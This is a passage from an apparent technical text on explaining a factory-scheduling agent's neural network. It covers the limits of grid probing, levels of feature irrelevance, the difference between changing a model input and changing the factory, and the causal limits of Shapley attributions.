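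It is best to record product 8's lead over product 5 as well as the agent's choice. A planner could then find the stock level at which the agent would stop switching to product 8, and see how close the current decision is to that point.

A grid can miss a narrow spike between two of its values. Bilodeau and colleagues show how to limit this risk if the output can't change faster than a known rate. A spike of a given height must then have a minimum width, so randomly chosen values will probably hit it. Suppose a model's output never changes faster than its input, and the question is whether moving the input by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. By their formula, five runs have a 92% chance of detecting such a change, with no false alarms. Ten inputs that change together require about 20,000 runs for a chance above 90%, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs.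 How fast a trained network's output can change is usually unknown, so in practice the developer has to choose a grid and accept some risk of missing a spike.

If changing an input doesn't change the output, that result also holds only for the range the developer tried. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish three conditions, from weakest to strongest: the input's slope is zero at one point, the input has no effect in a region around the case, or it has no effect anywhere. A zero slope at one point doesn't prove either of the stronger conditions. For example, a product's stock might have no effect between 6 and 10 hours but a large effect below 30 minutes, where the low-stock penalty applied in training.

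### Changing the input and changing the factory

Direct queries describe the model exactly, but a planner who asks about more stock usually means adding units to the buffer, which can change more than one of the network's inputs. Suppose the final stations need 18 units in the next 24 hours and use 3 an hour until they have all 18. With 6 units in the buffer, the stock lasts 2 hours and the unmet demand is 12. Adding 3 units extends the stock to 3 hours and lowers the unmet demand to 9. Criticality therefore falls from 6 to 3, whereas changing the buffer duration alone would lower it only to 4. Adding another 3 units lowers it to 1.5, while the top row of the table gives 3.

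Changing only the stock input shows how the network would respond to a faulty stock counter. To predict the effect of a real change in stock, the developer should use the factory simulation to produce the new situation, so that demand, buffer duration and fill level change together, and then give all 33 inputs to the network. This also avoids testing the network on impossible combinations of inputs.

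Even then, the query shows only the agent's next decision. Everything the agent and the final stations do before Thursday affects whether the extra stock would prevent idle time that day. To find out, the developer has to run the simulation to the end of the week with and without the extra units, and the result is only as accurate as the simulation.

When a model predicts an outcome, a more serious mistake is to assume that changing an input will change the outcome as it changes the prediction. Suppose a model uses a low-stock alarm to predict whether a final station will soon be idle. Disconnecting the alarm lowers the predicted risk but does not refill the buffer. If planners rely on the alarm, disconnecting it could even increase the idle time.

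Raskutti and colleagues distinguish several ways in which a feature can be irrelevant. The alarm can be irrelevant in some of these ways but not others, for example if it depends only on the stock, nobody reacts to it, and the model now receives the stock figure and doesn't use the alarm.

| Question about the alarm | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does changing it change the model's output? | No |
| Does it carry information about idle time? | Yes |
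| Does it add information once the stock is known? | No |
| Would the best possible predictions get worse without it? | No, if the stock is still available |
| Does switching it off change the idle time? | No |

An attribution method can answer at most some of these questions, and its value function determines which ones. Neither marginal nor conditional Shapley values would show what happens when someone switches the alarm off. According to Sarpong and Commey, attributions describe causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose, and these assumptions are rarely stated in studies and hold even more rarely.

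The factory's records alone can't settle such questions either. On busy days, the rush could both lower the stock of product 8 and cause idle time. Low stock and idle time would then occur together even if one didn't cause the other. A planner could learn more by building up extra stock of product 8 in randomly chosen weeks and comparing the idle time with that in the other weeks.
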